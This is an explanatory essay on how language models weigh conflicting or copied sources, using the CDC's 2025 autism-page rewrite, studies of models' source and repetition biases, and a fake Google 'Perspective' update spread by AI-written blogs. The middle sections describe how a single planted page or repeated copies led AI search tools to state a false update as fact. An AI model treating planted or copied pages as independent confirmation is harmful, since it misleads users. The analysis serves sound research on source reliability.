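Arithmetic can show that a confidence interval is too narrow, but it rarely settles a disagreement between health authorities. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. A model that opened the page in October and again in December would have found opposite claims.

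### The rewritten page

In the old version of its page, *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), the CDC told readers that researchers had found no link between autism and any vaccine ingredient. According to Koda, a CNN reporter, the agency changed the page at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist. Kennedy's press secretary told McKinnon (2025), of the Daily Signal, that the new text reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

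In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC said that its earlier denial of a link was "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research had not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. But it kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", and added an asterisk. According to the footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

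Kennedy's department edited the page again in July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support its nominee for CDC director. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (Owermohle, 2026) quotes a new sentence, "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that after the edit, the page still claimed that studies had not ruled out a link. On 30 July, Cassidy said the administration had committed to removing more misinformation (Owermohle, 2026, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*).

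Other health bodies disagree with the CDC about vaccines and autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics holds that studies have repeatedly found no credible link between the two. In December 2025, the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed its finding of no causal link. In AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), a group of national organisations called the CDC's new claim false and cited dozens of studies covering millions of people.

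### Goldman's novice

The **novice-expert problem** is how to decide which experts to believe without being an expert oneself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, focuses on a novice who faces two experts with conflicting views. The novice either has no opinion on the subject or has too little confidence in that opinion to use it to choose between the experts.

Default trust doesn't help a novice choose between two experts who disagree. Burge's Acceptance Principle gives the novice an initial entitlement to believe each expert, but the novice can't reasonably believe both. Goldman therefore sets aside the dispute about default trust and looks for evidence the novice could use to choose. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

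Unlike this novice, a language model has probably learned a good deal about autism research in training, and it may have an opinion. But part of that opinion may come from the old CDC page and the many articles that repeated it. If the model used its opinion to choose between the CDC and the pediatricians, it could be counting the CDC's earlier view as its own independent judgment.

Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

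1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
2. agreement by further experts
3. appraisals of the experts by people able to judge them, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

### The arguments on the page

Goldman thinks novices can't assess many of the statements in an expert's argument, because doing so takes expertise. They may still be able to judge whether one side answers the other's objections, and they can check some of the logic.

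The CDC's main argument is that studies haven't ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, but no number of studies could do that completely. Even if a study of a million children found the same rate of autism with and without a vaccine, the vaccine might still have a tiny effect, or affect a small group that the researchers didn't examine separately. The same argument would prevent anyone from ruling out any other proposed cause of autism, however implausible.

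The agency also applies different standards to different evidence. It discounts studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because they are retrospective and can't prove causation. But it cites the parallel rise in vaccine doses and autism diagnoses as a reason for more research, even though such a correlation is much weaker evidence than those studies.

The CDC does something similar with a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines. The study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders overall, but the CDC points to a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium in children born between 2007 and 2018. A study that makes many comparisons will often produce a few striking results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

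The agency's best argument concerns the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. In 2012, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between that vaccine and autism. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 agreed. For MMR, the CDC acknowledges that reviewers found a "high strength of evidence" that the vaccine is not associated with autism. A careful reader should be more confident about MMR than about the diphtheria vaccine, but a shortage of good studies on a vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism. The CDC already had all of these reviews when it published the old version of the page.

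A model can use this kind of evidence better than most lay people. The CDC gives page numbers for the reviews it cites, and a model with access to those reviews could check the quotations in a few minutes. It may need to be told to do so, because models often overlook flaws in a source's argument when nobody asks them to review it.

### Agreement by further experts

The UCLA autism centre joined the CDC's critics the day after the rewrite, calling the new text an "unprecedented distortion" of what researchers know (UCLA CART, 2025). But Goldman warns novices against simply counting experts. If a follower would repeat whatever a leader said, whether it was true or false, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the opinion of anyone who has already heard the leader.

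In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. (C. A. J. Coady, who wrote *Testimony*, is a different philosopher.) One possible exception is a follower who chose a leader carefully after watching many of the leader's rivals make mistakes. A novice who knew nothing about the leader could learn something from that choice.

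Kennedy's department and the CDC should count as one source on this question, because he runs the department and directed the agency to change its page. The critics aren't fully independent either, since they rely on many of the same studies, but they could have read those studies and disagreed. Autism organisations also have a strong reason to publicise any real cause of autism they find.

A model can collect all these statements much faster than a parent can, but it may not count them properly, because search results don't show which bodies assessed the studies themselves and which repeated someone else's conclusion.

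International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds, as Confusion Persists* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,904 US adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. When interviewers gave both the CDC's position and that of the pediatricians who criticize it, 55% chose the pediatricians', 18% chose the CDC's, and 27% were unsure. The survey is weak evidence about autism because few respondents are experts, but it suggests that many lay people don't simply defer to the CDC.

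### Credentials and familiar names

The CDC's name is normally an excellent credential, but its page on vaccines and autism has no named author, so readers can't check the writer's training. Erica Schwartz, who became director in August 2026, has degrees in medicine and law. Her credentials add little support to the page, because she arrived nine months after it was rewritten and reports to Kennedy.

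Goldman also counts informal appraisals by people who can judge the experts. Autism researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* raised many concerns about the agency's credibility. They are qualified to judge the CDC's page, but they are also parties to the dispute, so a novice shouldn't treat them as neutral.

Models may rely too much on a source's name. Khan and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six providers on tasks such as recommending news, selecting research papers and choosing a shopping site. Several models consistently preferred certain named sources. These preferences could outweigh the content and persisted despite instructions to avoid them. Khan and colleagues attribute some models' apparent preference for left-leaning news to greater trust in certain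 outlets rather than to what the articles said.

Preferring a respected journal to an unknown one is often sensible, but a lay person who has heard of neither can't do it. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs clear faults in the content. A model that learned to trust the CDC from text written before November 2025 might extend that trust to the new page. Khan and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens with health advice.

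### Interests, biases and a political agreement

Kennedy campaigned against vaccines for years, so he has an interest in the page's conclusion. A model probably has this information already, and can find it in seconds if it doesn't. But in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, the six models that judged an analyst's statistics hardly changed their estimates when they were told of a conflict of interest. A suspicious parent might well be better than a model at taking Kennedy's interest into account.

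On its rewritten page, the CDC accuses health agencies of having spread the old claim "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". Officials who want people to vaccinate their children do have a motive to overstate how safe vaccines are. A critic could add that many pediatricians are paid to give vaccines. But the studies come from researchers around the world, and these motives could explain the findings only if they biased many of those researchers in the same direction.

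Because of Cassidy's agreement, the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" would have stayed on the page whether or not the agency believed it, so a model should not treat it as evidence of the agency's view after the rewrite. A search engine could still show the heading as a snippet, without the footnote. A model that relied on the snippet would cite the CDC for a claim that the agency disputes a few lines later.

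### Track records

Goldman points out that novices can sometimes check an expert's past predictions even when they couldn't have made those predictions themselves. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still go outside and see whether it happens. Novices have no equally simple way to check whether vaccines cause autism.

The rewritten page promised results from a federal investigation of autism's causes. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Kennedy's research had yet to produce evidence linking autism to vaccines. This counts slightly against his view, but nine months is a short time for research.

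It is also unclear whose record a reader should consider. The CDC has a long history of reliable health advice, but the Associated Press' *CDC director draws doubts from employees and ire from legislators* reports that about 30% of the CDC's staff have left under Kennedy. Employees told the AP that website updates once stopped completely until an acting communications director could approve them. The CDC's past record is weaker evidence about its newer pages if different people produced them under different procedures.

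Some of the CDC's newer statements are easier to check. The agency now counts only about half of the measles-associated deaths that states report. Schwartz says the difference comes from a uniform definition, which may be a good reason. A model could compare the two counts and read the definition, which few lay people would take the time to do.

### Identifying the better record and using it

Even when a model has the relevant track records, it may not use them. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In the simplest comparison, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8.

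Zhang and colleagues asked each model which source had the better record. In a separate request, without the model's earlier answer, they asked which claim it supported. They then swapped the two records, left the rest of the scenario the same, and asked again. If one source supports claim A and the other supports claim B, the effect of the swap is:

shift = P(model chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B when A's source has it)

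A shift of 0 points means the swap made no difference overall, and a shift of 100 means the model always chose the claim from the source with the better record. The table gives some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when reports had separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
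| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better record, but the swap had no overall effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time.

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either claim as the right answer, because the scenario leaves the dispute open. Still, if nothing else favours either side, there is a good argument for following the source with the better record. Suppose the records give the sources' true accuracy, and exactly one of the two claims is correct. The source with 7 out of 8 is seven times as likely to be right as wrong, while the source with 4 out of 8 does no better than a coin toss. The odds are therefore 7 to 1 in favour of the better source's claim. Eight reports are a small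 sample, so a reader should be less confident than those odds suggest, but that is no reason to choose the other claim.

The last column measures how much a model's choices changed when reports came from separate original observations instead of one shared observation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly, while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded. But GPT-6 Sol did respond to shared origins in another comparison, where two speakers made the same claim based on either one original record or two. It shifted by 42.3 points there, and GPT-5.4 shifted by 75.0. Perhaps GPT-6 Sol relied so heavily on past accuracy in the first comparison that shared origins had little effect.

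Some models also responded to the order of the reports, although order has no bearing on which report is true. Changing the order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, while swapping the sources' records shifted them by only 0.7. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, most of the models were right at least 96% of the time, so a test that used only questions settled this way would not have revealed these differences.

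### Telling a model to use the record

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. They restated the relevant facts in plain prose, organised the same facts by source, or added a general rule for weighing evidence. They also tried adding irrelevant text of similar length, to check whether a longer prompt alone would change the results.

Restating the facts raised Qwen3.5-27B's shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all 500 scenarios. Organising them by source made almost no further difference. Adding the rule raised the shift by another 39.2 points, to 64.4. Qwen3.6-27B ended at 65.0. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed its use of the sources' records, but the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

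Even the irrelevant text made the larger models less sensitive to the order of reports. In Qwen3.5-27B, the order effect fell from 41.8 points to 16.0, so such an improvement doesn't by itself show that a model understood the evidence better. As a side effect, the rule made Qwen3.5-27B less sensitive to when events happened, which can matter as much as a source's record.

These results suggest that a developer should have a model state what is known about each source and then tell it how to use that information. But the scenarios gave the models exact records, and nobody can score the CDC's statements on autism out of eight. A model would have to decide which past statements count and whether the people responsible for them still control the page.

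### Answering the question and reporting the dispute

Suppose a parent asks a model whether vaccines cause autism. The model could give one authority's answer or report that authorities disagree.

The best argument for giving one answer is that the parent has to decide what to do and usually can't assess the studies. Giving both sides equal space would make the evidence look more evenly divided than it is, and would let anyone who controls an official website create a dispute by editing a page. Health agencies employ specialists so that parents don't have to read hundreds of papers, and a model that reopens every settled question wastes that work.

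A model that defers to one authority needs to choose the right one. If it had always followed the CDC, its answer would have changed in November 2025 because Kennedy ordered a change. A developer could tell the model to follow the view that most qualified bodies share, but it would then have to compare experts, which deference was supposed to avoid. Restricting its search to approved medical sites wouldn't help when two of them disagree.

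The best argument for reporting the dispute is that a dominant authority can be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization said publicly that COVID-19 was not airborne. Some scientists who studied airborne particles disagreed, and the organisation later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A model that gave only the official view would have left out the correct one. A Reuters Institute paper on journalism and expertise (2026) likewise argues that democracy needs "adversarial exchanges, not quiet consensus". Leaving out the dispute may also reduce trust, because a parent who later finds the CDC's page may suspect that the model concealed it and trust the rest of its answer less.

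When a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should answer the question first. It could report that large studies have found no link, that the evidence is strongest for MMR, and that researchers have studied some infant vaccines less. It should then explain that the CDC has disputed this conclusion since November 2025, that Kennedy directed the change, and that the main pediatric and autism organisations reject the agency's new position. This helps the parent understand why an official page contradicts the answer.

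In other disputes, a model should treat the two sides more evenly. In 2024, a US government panel recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40, while the American Cancer Society recommended them every year from 45, with the option of starting at 40. Both groups had relevant expertise and similar evidence, but they weighed the benefits of early detection against false alarms differently. A model that gave a 42-year-old woman only one of these recommendations would be deciding for her how to weigh them.

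## A Google update that never happened and the counting of copies

Websites often agree only because they copied one another, whereas health bodies that agree about vaccines may have assessed the research separately. In *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, the search specialist whose remarks prompted Germain's hot-dog test, describes a case in which websites agreed about a Google update that never happened.

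In September 2025, she asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news on search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of helping websites rank well. Perplexity answered that Google had just released a "Perspective" core update, which emphasised "deeper expertise" and "completion of the user journey". A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks pages, and it can make a website lose a large share of its visitors.

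Ray doubted the answer at once. Google hadn't named a core update in years, it already had a search feature called Perspectives, and nobody had messaged her about a change that would have alarmed her whole profession. The two pages Perplexity cited turned out to be AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

The official record supports her. Search Engine Land, a trade news site, counted three core updates and one spam update in 2025. Google lists core updates in March and June, and the third came in December.

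### How one error gained witnesses

Many website owners did see a sharp fall that September in impressions, Google's count of how often a page appears in search results. Rubix Studios, an Australian web company, notes that the fall coincided with Google's removal of a setting that let people view 100 results at once. Programs that track rankings had used this setting and had probably been inflating the counts. Google was also running a real spam update, which lasted from 26 August to 22 September according to its *August 2025 spam update* (2025). Owners looking for the cause of the fall could find an explanation in the invented update.

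Ray's theory is that one AI-written article made up a detail, sites with automated publishing copied it, and further sites copied them. Nobody has identified the first page, so this remains a theory, but it fits the pages that survive. The error probably gained its apparent witnesses in roughly these steps:

1. Website owners saw their impressions fall and looked for a cause.
2. At least one page, probably written by a machine, blamed a "Perspective" update.
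3. Other sites repeated the claim and added details.
4. Perplexity retrieved two of these pages and cited both.
5. People then read the claim in an answer with two citations, while more sites went on publishing it.

The added details made the copies look like separate reports. LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update* lists three "pillars" of the update (Expertise Depth, User Journey Completion and Fresh Perspective Value) and says it caused "over 40% ranking volatility", a figure readers could easily assume the agency had measured. Jazel Auto's *Google's "Perspective" Update* explains the same three ideas to car dealers and adds three new measures of page quality. BizStim's *Depth and Intent Satisfaction* also describes a gradual rollout and an unnamed online shop whose search traffic rose by 20%.

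Ray publicly warned about the error on 26 September, in a post that Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reproduces. One person replied that he had seen a blog mention the update and asked whether the blog was spreading false information. Two months later, Yhuel (2025) still presented the three pillars to web publishers as fact in *Google's September 2025 Update*.

In April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI features still described the update as real when Ray asked about it. She blames repetition, and says that enough citations are basically all such a system needs to accept a claim. Her own test in January 2026 suggests that one page may be enough. She posted an AI-generated article about another imaginary core update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim, although her site was the only one making it.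 ChatGPT repeated it too, but warned that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Perplexity might therefore have accepted the September update from a single page, so the case alone can't show how much the copies mattered.

### What a second report adds

Two reports are **independent** if, once the truth is fixed, one does not make the other more likely. Suppose two neighbours look out of their own windows and each says that it is raining. Their reports are independent if they tend to agree only because the rain causes both. If the second neighbour never looked outside and is repeating the first, the reports are not independent, because the second would have matched the first whatever the weather.

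Alvin Goldman's warning about followers who repeat whatever their leader says rests on a more general test. For someone who has already heard one source make a claim, the value of a second source's report is this ratio:

P(second source makes the claim, given that the first did and it is true) / P(second source makes the claim, given that the first did and it is false)

The second report adds support only if the ratio is greater than 1. A site that automatically republishes every article about Google has a ratio of exactly 1. If the sources are independent, the first report doesn't change either probability, so the ratio is the second source's own likelihood ratio.

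In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a claim is true, then finds five pages that make the claim. An author working alone would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

If all five authors worked alone, the model should multiply the odds by 4 five times. The odds become 1,024 to 1, and the probability is 1,024/1,025, or 0.999. If the last four authors copied the first, their pages don't change the odds, which stay at 4 to 1, and the probability is 4/5, or 0.80.

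Now suppose each of the four later authors copies the first page half of the time and works alone the other half. The chance that such an author makes the claim is:

- if the claim is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
- if the claim is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Each later page therefore has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Together, the five pages bring the odds to 4 × 1.5⁴, or 20.25 to 1, and the probability to 0.95.

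The figure of 0.95 is right for a model that can't tell which authors copied. If the model learned that exactly two of the later four had copied, it could count the other three pages in full, which would give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, and a probability of about 0.98. The figure also depends on how often authors working alone make the claim, even if the likelihood ratio stays at 4. If they made it 40% of the time when it was true and 10% when it was false, the probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.91, because copying would explain more of the agreement.

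How the model counts the pages matters most when it also has evidence against the update. Suppose it checks Google's list and finds no such update, and Google would omit a real core update only 1% of the time. The model should then multiply the odds that the update happened by 0.01.

| How the later four authors work | Probability from the five pages | Probability after checking Google's list |
|---|---|---|
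| Always alone | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Copying half of the time | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Always copying | 0.80 | 0.04 |

A model that mistook five copies for five witnesses would still be fairly confident after finding that Google had no record of the update.

The example also assumes that the model came across these five pages by chance, which a search engine makes unlikely. Among a thousand blogs written independently, about 200 would make the claim even if it were false. A search for the update by name would return some of those 200 and few of the 800 that never mentioned it, so five agreeing results would be likely whether or not the update had happened. Reports found this way are therefore weak evidence, even when they are independent.

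### Copiers who check

Goldman's test requires only that a source would be less likely to repeat a claim if the claim were false. A copier can meet that condition, so a source doesn't have to be independent to pass.

A person who repeats someone else's claim can add support for it by choosing carefully whom to copy, like the follower David Coady describes, who has watched a leader's rivals make mistakes. Jennifer Lackey argues more broadly in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013) that someone can rely on another person's word while still assessing that person's reliability, watching for reasons to doubt the claim, and taking some responsibility for the resulting belief. Agreement from such a person can add support, even though they got the claim from someone else.

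Suppose an editor reads about the Perspective update on a blog and checks Google's list before repeating the story. If the update is real, she finds it and always publishes. If it isn't, she drops the story nine times out of ten. Her ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, so her report is stronger evidence than one from an author working alone, whose ratio was 4. Together, her report and the original blog post bring the odds to 40 to 1.

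Choosing a good source adds less evidence. If an editor always follows one news agency because it has been right for years, a reader who already knows the agency's track record learns almost nothing from her agreement with it.

Neither reply works for the pages about the Perspective update. The writers could have checked Google's list in a minute, and by late November they could also have found Ray's warning. A named author and a confident tone are poor signs that anyone checked. Yhuel, for example, writes that she consulted experts on her team about tips for improving a website, but she gives no source for the update itself.

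### Two users, one table

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, treat repeated claims. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers used facts about fictional people, places and products so that the models couldn't already have the answers. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. For example, two tables about a Sarah Kim might give different nationalities.

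They then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a private person or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. Each model had to choose between two answers, and they measured how the source changed its probabilities:

preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives a nationality a 50% probability without sources and 65% when a registry supports it and a social media user contradicts it, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders because many models favour answers in a certain position.

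All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. These preferences are sensible starting points for many factual questions, though Schuster and colleagues don't claim that models ought to have this ranking.

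Next, they set a government agency against social media users in three arrangements and measured how far the preference moved from its original value.

| What the model saw for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.90 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 points |

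When the social media claim appeared in two separate tables, every model came to prefer it to the government's claim, even if both tables came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models generally still preferred the government's claim.

The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of users supporting the claim. How much a second user's support should count is debatable, since identical tables may suggest that one user copied the other. But whether the claim appears in one table or two shouldn't matter when the same two users support it, and this changed the effect more than fivefold. One user repeating the claim had nearly 90% of the effect of a second user with a separate table, though the repetition should add nothing, because a user would repeat a false claim as readily as a true one.

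When a claim with no source appeared twice, most models came to favor it over an attributed claim that appeared once. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the illusory truth effect.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of each source and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

### Training a model to count a copy once

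They had more success with fine-tuning, or further training, of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the test. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match its answers. The teacher saw each conflict without repetition. The student saw it both without repetition and with one of the tables repeated. Training reduced this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

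D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second term has four times the weight and trains the student to give the same answer after seeing a claim twice that the teacher gives after seeing it once.

They trained the student on newspapers and private people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a repeated claim from a social media user opposed a government agency, the shift caused by repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. When the repeated claim had no source, the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the student kept 72.5% of the teacher's original preference for the government. So the training carried over to kinds of source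 the student hadn't seen.

The student learned something narrower than Goldman's test. It learned to discount exact copies, which a developer could often remove before the model saw them, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. The training didn't teach it to work out whether two differently worded pages have the same origin. The tables also didn't show whether two users had found the same fact separately, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the student gives an independent second witness enough weight.

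The main experiment is also limited because the models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when Schuster and colleagues added that option, but a model that could reason might notice that it had read the same table twice. The models are also older and smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Some newer models discount reports when told that the reports share an origin, as GPT-5.4 did in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, but web pages seldom supply that information.

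### One argument in several versions

Copies on the web rarely match word for word, so tests with reworded text are closer to Ray's case. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 paragraphs from real web pages.

Naphade recorded each model's answers to 200 randomly chosen questions without any documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed each answer. In one condition, the documents were different paragraphs from the web. In the other, they were another model's rewordings of a single paragraph. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and, when it did, how many documents this took on average.

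| Model | Changed, different paragraphs | Changed, reworded copies | Documents needed, different paragraphs | Documents needed, reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Reworded copies changed more answers than different paragraphs did in every model, but different paragraphs needed fewer documents to change an answer. For Llama, different paragraphs changed more answers when there were only one or two documents, and copies overtook them as the number grew.

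Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus. This is probably part of the explanation, but ten versions of one clear paragraph may also be persuasive because they all stay on topic. In the full set, by contrast, about three-quarters of the paragraphs received the lowest rating for strength, and different authors often add qualifications or discuss side issues. The paragraphs also had no web addresses or dates, so the models couldn't use these to judge their sources.

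When the models first saw one paragraph on each side, repetition changed their answers less often. Llama then gave more weight to different paragraphs than to copies, though some smaller models still favoured copies in certain cases. This is a reason for a model to search for pages that deny a claim. A search for "Perspective update" finds mostly believers, but adding "fake" might turn up Ray.

Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers. But Naphade asked for the reasoning after the models had answered, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason first. Asking a model which document influenced it most isn't much help either, since Llama named the right one for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

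### Tracing pages to a common origin

To count sources correctly, a model needs signs that one page depends on another, and shared errors are among the best. Independent witnesses often agree because what they say is true, but they seldom invent the same falsehood. Editors of ancient texts have long used shared copying mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from which.

The blogs about the Perspective update share several inventions. LeadAdvisors and *Google's September 2025 Algorithm Update Destroyed Traditional SEO Overnight* (2025), a post on a different site, both describe a local ranking system called "Proximity-Plus". LeadAdvisors and BizStim both mention "Mobile-First Indexing 2.0". Suppose one writer in a thousand would come up with the name "Proximity-Plus" unaided, while half of those who copied a page containing it would keep the name. Finding it on a second page would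 then be 500 times as likely if the pages were connected as if they weren't.

But a shared name shows only that the pages have a common origin, which could have been Google. If Google had announced a system called Proximity-Plus, careful reporters would all have used the term, so the model has to check whether Google ever announced one.

Bernstein (2026), in *I watched an SEO fake a Google update*, confuses two updates in Ray's story. He claims that Ray invented the September update and planted it in a handful of AI-generated posts. Ray says she found that update in Perplexity's answer; the one she invented was the January update with the pizza. If later articles also credit her with inventing the September update, they probably depend on his account or one like it, and a model shouldn't count them as separate reports of what she did.

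Shared distinctive phrases can reveal copying, but a language model can reword an article in seconds. Frostbite Marketing gives a differently worded account of a September core update. It tells readers to compare their traffic on 4 and 22 September and refers them to an official Google announcement. A program that looked only for matching phrases might count this account as a separate source.

Dates help because a page can't copy something that hasn't been written yet. Yhuel's article of 26 November can't be the source of an answer Perplexity gave in September. But some pages, such as Jazel Auto's, have no date, and others have dates that are hard to believe. The post that mentions Proximity-Plus is dated September 2025 but describes the effects of the update "months later". An early date also doesn't prove that later authors read the page.

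Citations are the most direct way to trace a claim, if they are honest. Frostbite Marketing recommends Search Engine Land's coverage, but that site's count for the year rules out a September core update. LeadAdvisors credits Search Engine Journal with reports of data problems around the rollout, but in April 2026 that journal published Ray's article explaining that no rollout had happened. A model that followed these references instead of just counting them as apparent support would have found good reasons to doubt the update.

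The links in an AI answer are less reliable. Ray cites a New York Times investigation that found the linked sources didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers in Google's AI Overviews. Many copied pages, including Yhuel's, give no source.

Pages can also depend on one another when nobody has copied anything. Two bloggers might ask the same language model why their impressions fell and publish the same wrong answer. Their posts might be worded differently and would have no link or earlier page in common, but both would come from one source. Human authors can share a cause of error too. Two analysts might both misread the fall in impressions as a loss of visitors without reading each other's work.

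A claim can be true even if every copy of it comes from the same source. When twenty newspapers print the same news agency's report of an earthquake, a model has one source for it, and probably a good one. The model should give the report the weight the agency deserves, and more if some of the newspapers also sent their own reporters.

The hardest copy for a model to detect may be in its own weights. Ray believes that pages about the Perspective update have already entered the training data of newer models. If so, a model could recall the update, search for it, and find five pages that match its memory. The match would be weak evidence, because the memory may come from those same pages. The model should look for a source that doesn't depend on the blogs, and for a core update the obvious one is Google's list.

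## A subagent's report and whether it passes on knowledge

A model that doubts the Perspective update can check Google's list of updates. On a larger job, an orchestrator often sends a subagent to check instead. The orchestrator then relies on the subagent as well as on Google, and the subagent may have misread the list or never opened it.

### A lead agent and its researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the lead agent in the company's Research system divides up a question. It typically starts three to five subagents at once and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task. The subagents evaluate what they find as they search, and the lead agent may start more subagents after reading their reports. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the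 documents and the lead agent's report to find where each citation belongs.

In Anthropic's example, a multi-agent system had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It split the job among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent, searching slowly in sequence, did not. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Part of this gain probably comes from the extra work, since multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

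Anthropic describes no step for checking a subagent's findings against its sources before the lead agent uses them. The citation agent starts only after the research is over, and by then a false finding may already have affected what the lead agent looked for next.

Programming agents now divide work in a similar way. Wang and Mannby (2026) note in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both come with subagents, which Anthropic and OpenAI recommend for searches across many files. The subagents often run on cheaper, weaker models than the orchestrator.

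### The transmission view

**Transmission** means passing on knowledge that the speaker already has, and **generation** means giving the hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks. On the transmission view, testimony can only transmit knowledge. Gretchen's neighbour can learn from her that the bakery is closed only if Gretchen knows it is. If Gretchen is guessing, her neighbour doesn't know it either, even if the guess is right.

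The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that defenders of this view make:

1. **Necessity:** a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.
2. **Sufficiency:** if a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated defeaters, then the hearer knows it too.

Defenders often compare testimony with memory. A person can know something by remembering it only if they knew it earlier. Defenders think testimony carries knowledge between people much as memory carries it over time.

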